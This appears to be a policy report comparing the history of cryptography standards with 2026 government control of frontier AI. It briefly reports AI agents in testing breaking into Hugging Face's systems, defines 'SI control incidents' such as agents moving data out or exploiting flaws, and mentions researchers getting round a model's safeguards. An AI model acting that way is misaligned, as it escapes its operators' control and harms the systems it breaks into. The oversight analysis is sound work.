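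The delegates had technical complaints too. The NSA had at first published little about how it designed or tested the ciphers, and some delegates thought the security margins were thin. They had become much less willing to take the agency's word because ISO had accepted Dual_EC in 2005 despite an unexplained constant. Although these delegates refused the ciphers, another ISO committee adopted both for radio-frequency tags.

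### The post-quantum contest and the lawsuit

A large quantum computer could break RSA and Diffie–Hellman, including the elliptic-curve version. Nobody has built one, but an eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it if one is built. In 2016 NIST began a contest for public-key methods that would resist quantum attack, and it received 69 acceptable entries the following year. NIST published the first resulting standards in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for establishing shared keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

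Public attacks again eliminated some candidates, one of them very late. Tech Monitor's *Vulnerabilities reported in post-quantum encryption algorithm* reports that Belgian researchers broke an entry called SIKE in 2022, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. SIKE had been under public scrutiny for nearly five years. According to SC Magazine's *Post-quantum algorithm vulnerable to side channel attacks*, NIST officials observed that each round had exposed an unforeseen weakness in one of the algorithms, and they kept three possible replacements for ML-KEM in reserve.

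Bernstein doubted that NIST had limited the NSA's involvement. In March 2022 he filed a Freedom of Information Act request for records about the agency's role, and in August he sued because NIST had not supplied them. He had helped design several entries, which gave him expertise and a stake in the outcome. NIST has maintained that it received comments from the NSA but made the decisions itself. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, told Bloomberg in May 2022 that the new standards would contain no back doors. He said the agency had tested the candidates and had not entered any of its own algorithms.

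NIST had promised transparency after Dual_EC, but an outsider who wanted to check the NSA's part in the next major standard still had to go to court. The late reply to the records request is not evidence of sabotage.

### ML-KEM alone or combined

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes the TLS protocol for web encryption, had to decide how TLS should use ML-KEM. One option was a hybrid, which combines the results of ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve exchange into the key, so an attacker has to break both. The IESG, the steering group that approves the IETF's standards, accepted three hybrids as a proposed standard, which the IETF published in August 2026. A separate draft by Connolly (2026), *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, lets the two sides of a connection use ML-KEM alone.

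Bernstein (2025) formally complained that the chairs of the TLS working group had wrongly declared consensus to adopt this draft. He accused the NSA of trying to buy the IETF's endorsement of weakened cryptography. The NSA sets the rules for equipment in US national security systems, so companies that sell such equipment have a reason to support what the agency wants. By August 2026, the cr.yp.to blog's series extending his case had reached *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026).

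Other opponents made arguments that did not assume bad faith. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, wrote that a hybrid adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond, a small overhead for protection against another failure like SIKE's. The cryptographer Tanja Lange objected that readers would take any published IETF document as an endorsement.

The NSA says in its published guidance that it does not require hybrids because it has confidence in ML-KEM, and because it thinks hybrids add complexity and would force users to change systems a second time when they drop the older method. Supporters of the draft made a more modest case. Dukhovni (2026) replied to Lee that publication would only give a stable specification to people who had already decided to use ML-KEM alone. Standards bodies for mobile networks and Wi-Fi wanted a specification like this to cite.

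iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA now points organisations to the IETF's hybrids, which does not fit the simplest version of the charge against the agency. The NSA still requires ML-KEM-1024, the strongest version of ML-KEM, for national security systems, but one of the three hybrids includes it.

The dispute also tested the IETF's procedures. After Bernstein appealed, a reviewer for the IETF agreed with the chairs that there had been rough consensus to adopt the draft. But after the first call for final objections, in November 2025, the chairs reported in the IETF's *WG Last Call* thread that there was no consensus to publish it unchanged. After a third call ended in July 2026, they declared rough consensus.

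In *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, the consultant Ivezic (2026) reports that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, the chairs declined to release further analysis. Ivezic thought their decision defensible but faulted them for giving a figure that nobody could check. The chairs were within their rights, because IETF rules leave rough consensus to their judgment, but the refusal was unwise in a dispute about hidden influence.

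By October 2026 the IESG, the IETF's steering group, had approved the draft on using ML-KEM alone in TLS, and the draft was waiting for final editing. The IETF will publish it for information only, without recommending the method. The registry of TLS options will carry a mark meaning that the IETF "has made no statement about the suitability" of the method.

The draft also cites the 2014 tests of Dual_EC by Checkoway and colleagues. When one side encrypts with ML-KEM, the other side recovers the exact random bits it used. If those bits came from a generator like Dual_EC, they could reveal the generator's state. A participant in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* answered that TLS already sends random bytes unencrypted, so a bad generator would be exposed anyway. A hybrid contains the same ML-KEM step, so this risk gives little reason to prefer a hybrid over ML-KEM alone.

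On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on structured lattices, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. An unreleased Claude model had found the attack, which requires a quantum computer. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that the machine would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. At the key sizes in use, the method is also much slower than known attacks. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices but still ranked both standards among the strongest available.

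MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography and to use hybrid schemes. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* adds that the panel asked NIST to standardise a wider variety of public-key systems, including less efficient ones.

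The result supports the IETF's hybrids less than it might seem. Their elliptic-curve exchange protects against a flaw in ML-KEM that an ordinary computer could exploit, like the one found in SIKE, but it would not stop anyone with a large quantum computer. Protection against a quantum attack on lattices would require a second post-quantum method based on different mathematics.

Most users have adopted NIST's algorithm with the extra protection. Cloudflare (2026), which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, said in April that post-quantum methods protected more than two-thirds of the human traffic it handled. In October 2025, when the share was about half, a single hybrid of ML-KEM and Curve25519 protected most of that post-quantum traffic, according to Preuß Mattsson (2025).

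## The means governments now apply to frontier AI

In 2026 no federal law required an American developer to get permission before releasing an AI model, but a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models for nearly three weeks. Officials tested other models before release, and the President asked the NSA to decide which models were capable enough to need special handling. The government relied on export regulations, voluntary agreements and an executive order.

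### The export directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. A letter followed at about 5:30 p.m.

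The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular item without first adding the item to the public control list. Its main demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

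The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which also govern encryption, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in an office in California. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The directive therefore applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. National Law Review warned that it could also apply to foreign staff at other companies whose software sent requests to the models in the background.

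Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. The company shut both models down for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running.

### The reasons for the directive

The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. According to News Times, it cited laws allowing controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* also identifies a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies.

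In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with senior officials, who were also worried about unauthorised access from China. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" when he later withdrew the controls. Diversion means a controlled item reaches someone who should not have it. The phrase would fit the concern about China, but it could also cover misuse by ordinary customers.

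Anthropic argued that the weakness was minor. In its tests, several less capable models already available could do what the Amazon report described. It also said government testers agreed that its old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic was defending its own product and reporting the testers' opinion itself. But if its test results are right, the shutdown kept little from attackers that they could not get from another model.

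The legal basis was also uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questioned whether letting someone use a model is an export at all. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. A model's answer might count as one, but the letter restricted the models themselves and did not specify which answers would contain controlled technology. The Commerce Department had said that potential access alone is not a release.

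Members of Congress also asked about the directive. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, called it a significant new use of export law, although the directive applied to only one company's model. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

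### How the controls ended

The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it said stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but blocked more harmless programming requests as well. The Tunisian website Noqta (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right in his letter to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

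Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that month only to a small group of approved customers after the government asked it to. The government issued no public order, and such a request has no legal force of its own, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused one.

### The rule on exporting weights

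The June letter dealt mainly with people using a model over the internet. Exporting the model itself means sending its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of the most powerful closed models to its control list. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for some companies from the United States and its close allies. The rule did not cover weights that a developer had published for anyone to download. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

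That left no general threshold in use above which a company needed a licence to export weights. Older restrictions still applied, such as those on embargoed countries and certain military users. The department could also impose controls on a single company by letter, as it did in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply export controls to both models and access to them.

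### Testing by NIST

The US government's main contact with AI companies for testing is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of NIST formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order kept the government's existing definition of AI, as Space.com noted in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, so the new term covers the same systems as the old one.

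CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with some or all of its safeguards removed, so that testers can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. Staff from other agencies may take part. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, but NIST has not said how many of the evaluations took place in one.

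CAISI publishes much less than it tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart did jointly publish reports on two American models in late 2024. CAISI's more recent public evaluations include several of Chinese models, which anyone can download and test without an agreement. It published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026.

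In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had reined in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, in *CAISI Letter* (2026), referred to reports that officials had told the unit to stop publishing its findings, and he asked them to let it keep publishing where possible. Any such instruction was not a complete ban, since CAISI later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the newspaper's report.

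CAISSI also helps to develop tests. In October 2026 Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses, which it had developed with the unit. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the best of about 30 models answered 67% correctly, and that models usually answered even when they recognised a possible danger. Scale keeps the test data private because a model that has seen the questions in training can score well without having the ability they are supposed to measure.

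### What Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA and NIST

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Anthropic letter, Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409. Its third section concerns the most capable models. It put three bodies in charge: the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Pentagon) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (acting for Homeland Security). They had 60 days for two tasks:

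- Develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
- Design a voluntary framework with developers. A company could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and help to choose those partners.

The order gives the NSA's director the decision on the threshold. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the director of CISA, along with other Pentagon officials where appropriate. NIST is not on that list, and its only role is as one of several bodies that the three leading agencies must consult about the section as a whole. The order does not mention CAISI.

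The wording leaves some doubt about how far the director's power extends. "Such a determination" most naturally refers to the threshold, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as also covering the decision on each model. The paper criticises the order for letting one official both set the standard and apply it, and proposes that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors.

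Breaking Defense (2026) noted that companies can decline to join the framework but cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. In practice, this matters most after a model's release, because the order does not require companies to hand over unreleased models. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing of new models. The licence requirement for Anthropic did not contradict this, because it came from the Commerce Department's separate powers, which the order left intact.

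CAISSI's published mandate partly overlaps with the NSA's role. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including hacking and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The NSA's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model could be dangerous in biology without being a covered frontier model under the order.

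### Which definitions are secret

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete but did not publish it. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Axios reported in September that officials at a meeting with companies did not let anyone scan or photograph the final text, so those present had to rely on memory.

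Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the framework's contents, as described by people who had attended the briefings. Covered models were closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. One source summed up the definition as the government telling companies that they would know when they were making a covered model. The framework excluded open models, which anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and record who did.

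| Definition or threshold | Who sets it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of cyber capability | NSA, Treasury and CISA | Nothing, because the process is classified |
| Threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Director of the NSA | Nothing; Axios reports that it is classified |
| Description of a covered model in the framework | White House, after comments from companies | Press accounts of an unpublished, unclassified text |
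| Criteria for trusted partners | Government and developers | None published by October 2026 |
| "SI control incident" | NIST, NSA and CISA | The full definition |

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting had agreed to the framework. Smaller developers who were not invited could not tell whether it would apply to them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in September.

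### The NSA as a user of AI

The NSA also wants these models for its own work. In August 2026 its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* noted that "access" could mean several things, such as using a company's service, running a copy on government computers or testing a model before release. Kosiba did not say whether any company had given the NSA an unreleased model.

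A separate national security directive in June had instructed intelligence and defence agencies to form close partnerships with AI companies and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. Defense One, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the NSA was experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The export controls temporarily cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5. According to Defense One (2026), Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. This account is second-hand and omits the test conditions, but it suggests why the agency was interested in such models.

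The government also used its position as a customer. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to lift some of its limits on military use. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

### Incident reports and outside audits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios found that the White House framework had no process for reporting such incidents publicly, and Congress had passed no law on the subject.

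In October, NIST's CAISSI, CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center published joint guidance on what to do when a model under test acts outside its instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an "SI control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Actions that an attacker told the agent to take do not count. The NSA (2026) gives examples of control incidents, such as an agent moving sensitive data to another system or using a software flaw to gain access.

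The guidance contains ten voluntary practices. It recommends that companies restrict agents' network access, prepare ways to shut the agents down and hire independent auditors. It also asks companies to report incidents and near misses to both CAISSI and the NSA's centre, and to tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

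An intelligence official also leads the wider policy. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a task force that has 120 days from early October to recommend what the federal government's role should be. On 3 December its members met the six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

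### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same work as CAISI. It started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers voluntarily give it access to their models, often before release, and it reports weaknesses for them to fix. It is not a regulator and cannot block a release. The institute has published results for named models, and anyone can use its testing software, Inspect. It withholds details that might help attackers or expose commercial secrets. It also works with the intelligence agencies. In April 2026 Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the institute, a civilian body. The American order, by contrast, put the NSA among the agencies running the programme.

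The European Union sets its threshold in a public law, the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate models below that level. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to regulators. A code of practice, which outside experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Signatories must examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They decide how much risk is acceptable, but must justify their limits in a report to the Commission's AI Office before they release a model. The full reports are confidential, and companies publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed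 the code, which is voluntary, while Meta refused. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and the Commission's power to fine them was due to begin in August 2026.

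## Which lessons from cryptography hold for defining AI safety

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gave export controls on cryptography as an example of poor regulation. Most later comparisons have also been about who may obtain the technology. The histories of DES and Dual_EC instead raise the question of who decides whether a technology is safe. They suggest five lessons for AI, though none carries over unchanged.

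### Who has made the comparison

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that export controls on encryption failed because anyone could copy the software at almost no cost. They see the same problem with open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, and add that experts can take their knowledge abroad. They also cite the satellite navigation system GPS as a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski expect allies to react to AI controls in the same way. An article in Lawfare, a legal and security website, reports that after the Anthropic directive the Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", but an advertisement doesn't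 show that many customers switched.

*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) applies the argument against key escrow to AI assistants. If an assistant can read encrypted messages to help a user, someone else could use the same access to track that user.

Other writers think encryption is only a partial guide. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of AI, accepts that AI and encryption pose many of the same problems, but argues that controls on AI must also cover training data. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* considers spyware a better precedent, because the difficulty there is knowing who the customer is. It cites a report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which export law allowed. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the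 Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points.

The comparison with cryptography is strongest for AI models whose weights are already public. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of training a frontier model at tens of millions of dollars and the cost of adapting an existing one at as little as $200. The comparison is weaker for building a new frontier model, because a programmer in 1991 could write a strong cipher at home, while the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI.

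The lead can also be measured. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it reached on average step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times. Foreign ciphers in 1999 were often as strong as American ones, so export controls then had less of a lead to protect.

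### Keep the body that defines safety apart from the one that gains from weakness

Dual_EC is the best evidence for this lesson. The NSA, which read foreign communications, supplied the constants, and NIST lacked the expertise to refuse them. But Congress had already separated the two roles in 1987, so legal separation was not enough. The NSA's advice had also strengthened the S-boxes in DES, and a civilian body that ignored that advice might have published a weaker cipher. The lesson is more defensible if it allows the civilian body to take advice from an intelligence agency, as long as the body has the staff to judge that advice and the power to reject it.

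It is harder to say who gains from weakness in AI than in cryptography. The NSA could read more messages if ciphers were weak, but it wants AI models that are good at finding software flaws, preferably before its opponents have them. That could give it a reason to set a threshold that suits its own access to models. Other parts of the government may want models with fewer limits. Wang and Gewirtz explain in *State control* that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned the use of the company's models in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A department in that position would prefer a definition of safety that left those uses out. These incentives do not show that anyone has altered a test.

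Companies have a conflict of interest too, since a lenient definition lets them release products sooner. The Federation of American Scientists proposed federally funded research centres as assessors partly because developers do not pay them. But the Defense Department would choose the centres, and they already work with the agencies whose judgment they would be checking, so they would be more independent of Anthropic or OpenAI than of the NSA. The same proposal would have NIST publish the criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that receive new models early. This might do more to limit the agencies, because outsiders could compare the agencies' choices with the criteria.

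### Publish the reasons for thresholds and test design

Critics of DES could see that its key was short, and they were right to object to it. They were apparently wrong to suspect the S-boxes, because they could not see the reasons for the design. Suspicion of an unexplained constant in Dual_EC was probably justified. The S-boxes and the constant looked much the same to outsiders, even though the S-boxes protected users and the constant made them vulnerable.

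The case for secrecy is still serious. DES users got a cipher that resisted an attack they had never heard of, and explaining its design fully would have revealed that attack to everyone. Government weapons specialists could similarly tell AI developers which chemistry answers a model should withhold, without explaining what makes those answers dangerous.

Some AI test results are also dangerous in themselves. A test may produce a working attack on widely used software, or a reliable way around a model's safeguards. A developer could use a published threshold to keep a model just below it, and a thief could use a ranking of models by hacking skill to choose which one to steal. Publishing a test's questions also spoils the test once models train on them, so Scale keeps DualChem's questions private.

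Cryptographers publish the procedure and hide only the key. A testing institute could likewise publish its method, the risk it is measuring, the number of questions and the reasons for the pass mark, while keeping the questions secret and replacing them if they leaked. The assessment of Kimi K3 shows that this is practical, because it published results and test conditions that don't reveal how to exploit a flaw. It reported that the model achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 browser flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. It also disclosed that testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards.

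This would still give outsiders less assurance than a published cipher does. Anyone can run an attack on DES and see whether it works. Researchers can download Kimi K3 and repeat some of the tests, but they need the companies' agreement to test the American models with their safeguards removed. They also cannot tell from a description whether the secret questions are any good. A second institute with access to the questions and the models could check this, but the public would then have to trust that institute.

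Even so, the need to hide questions does not justify setting the American threshold for a "covered frontier model" without giving public reasons. IBM could probably have published some of its design rules safely in 1977, and an agency could at least say what kind of harm its threshold is meant to prevent.

### Settle standards by open contest

The contest that produced AES persuaded people to trust a cipher without trusting the NSA. But contests can miss errors for years, as with SIKE, which researchers broke after nearly five years of public study.

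AI moves too quickly for a contest as long as the one for AES, which took NIST three years and nine months from announcement to choice of winner. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that in 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. A test that took as long to choose as AES might be too easy by the time anyone used it.

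Entrants in the AES contest agreed that a cipher was flawed if someone could find the key with less work than trying every possibility. People who work on AI safety have no such agreement about what counts as failure. The European code of practice covers four kinds of risk, while the American threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A contest could not settle which of these is right, because that depends partly on what people value.

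Contests look more useful for narrower tasks, such as measuring how well a model can hack or whether its safeguards hold. Teams could attack each other's tests by training models that pass them but still behave dangerously. Frontier companies would have to lend their models for the most realistic trials, but researchers could start with open-weight models, much as cryptographers learned by studying DES.

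### Expect a weakness imposed on some users to reach all

American servers still accepted export-grade keys 15 years after the United States stopped requiring them. The usual objection to applying this lesson to AI is that a frontier company runs its models on computers it controls, so it can give one customer a restricted version without weakening anyone else's and lift the restriction the same day. When the government withdrew its licence requirement in June 2026, nobody had to replace old code on millions of machines.

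But the restriction did affect everyone while it lasted, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a shift since the Cold War from controlling things to controlling relationships. Restoring a relationship is easier than removing a weak cipher, although customers may remember losing access.

Restrictions on foreign defenders could also harm Americans, because programmers in many countries maintain software that Americans use and might fix its flaws more slowly without the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country could lose access to frontier AI for its own defence while attackers used open-weight models that are nearly as capable.

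The lesson applies more directly to published weights, because a developer cannot recall or repair the copies. If a government required a backdoor in an open-weight model, every downloaded copy would contain that weakness. None of the American measures of 2026 requires one. Safeguards are different, because users can remove them. Another article in Lawfare cites research from May 2026 showing that people can do so quickly. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues in response that people can also defeat safeguards on closed models, and that this is no reason to omit them.

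### Rely on voluntary review only where the field is small

Wallerstein's 1982 National Academies appendix named three conditions that made voluntary review of cryptography papers workable. The field was small, the NSA was technically competent and used cryptography itself, and few papers caused a problem. He thought these conditions did not hold in other sciences, where a government would find it much harder to judge a single paper.

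They do not hold for AI research as a whole either. A single large machine-learning conference now accepts thousands of papers a year, too many for an agency to read before publication. But the answer is different for the American framework of 2026, which reviews models instead of papers.

| Condition | Cryptography papers in 1982 | AI papers today | Frontier models before release |
|---|---|---|---|
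| A small field | A few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year | No, thousands of papers a year | Yes, for closed American models from a handful of companies |
| A competent agency that uses the technology | Yes, the NSA | Only in some areas | Yes for hacking, less clearly for other risks |
| Few problem cases | 2 of about 46 papers | Probably | Probably not, because the review selects the most capable models |

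There are few enough companies for officials to know them all, but it is more doubtful that officials are competent to judge the risks. In 1982 the NSA knew which ideas its own codes depended on, so it could recognise a paper that threatened them. The developers of an AI model usually know more about it than any agency does, and the government reportedly acted against Fable 5 because of a weakness that Amazon's researchers had found. The NSA's experience with hacking also doesn't qualify it to judge biological risks or loss of human control.

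The third condition is the hardest to meet. A reviewer who objects to two papers in several years can negotiate over each one, but if most new frontier models raise a real concern, most reviews become disputes over very valuable products. The review also doesn't cover open-weight models or foreign developers who decline to take part.

Voluntary review of models may still work for a while, but partly because AI companies have seen what happened to Anthropic, whereas authors in 1982 could ignore the NSA's advice without penalty. A company's cooperation would therefore be weak evidence that it finds the review reasonable.

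### Whether states shaped the definitions in cryptography

Governments mostly influenced cryptography's parameters, constants and permitted uses, not its definitions. The NSA argued for a shorter key in DES and supplied the constants in Dual_EC. NIST wanted a signature standard that could not encrypt, and export rules limited the strength of ciphers sold to foreign customers. Academics doing open research defined what it means for encryption to be secure and for a generator's output to look random.

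Officials came closest to changing the definition of security when they decided how much security was enough. The Senate's summary reported IBM's view that a 56-bit key was more than adequate for business. With Clipper, the government implied that a telephone could be secure even though the government held its keys. FIPS validation led federal buyers, in practice, to treat "approved" as a substitute for "secure". But critics could check each of these claims against an independent standard. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko could show that Dual_EC's output was biased without seeing secret documents, because they could test it against a public definition of randomness.

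AI safety has no comparable definition. This makes secret tampering less of a danger in one way, since there is no accepted standard to weaken, but it also gives more power to whoever writes the first widely used definition. A government could leave out a risk, and critics would have no agreed measure to prove the omission. States can also add political aims. Wang and Gewirtz report that China requires security assessments and also tests how well models anticipate the government's political sensitivities. A model could pass the political test and still help someone build a weapon.

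### How far the source-code rulings reach model weights

The encryption lawsuits may limit what a government can do to people who publish AI research, but they probably protect model weights much less. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that courts protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Weights are often billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot read. He compares them to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. The district court in Bernstein's case had treated object code as protected language, but the appeals panel left it out of its ruling.

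Rozenshtein also thinks the Junger ruling defined expression too broadly. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, he argues that giving someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of possible lawsuits over AI licensing, similarly concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

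Some groups disagree or are less certain. The Abundance Institute told the government in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits its power to restrict the publication of open models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warned in its own comments that policy on open models may have to satisfy the same constraints, and it also led a joint letter on the subject (CDT, 2024). Rozenshtein himself accepts two exceptions. A ban on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, and someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation. In the second case, he expects the government could still win by showing an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech.

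Whether the First Amendment protects model weights may depend on when a court considers what the code does. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the gun-file company's appeal to the Supreme Court, describes a disagreement between lower courts. The Sixth Circuit first accepts that code is speech, then weighs its function when judging the restriction. The Third Circuit requires more evidence of expression before the First Amendment applies at all. Defense Distributed says its files are protected because they communicate information and cannot run by themselves. An AI developer could make a similar argument about weights, which also need separate software, but would have more trouble showing that people read them.

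A court could accept that the First Amendment gives model weights some protection and still allow a narrow control on a dangerous model. The Second Circuit ruled similarly in 2001, when it held that the First Amendment covered a program for unlocking DVDs but upheld an order against distributing the program.

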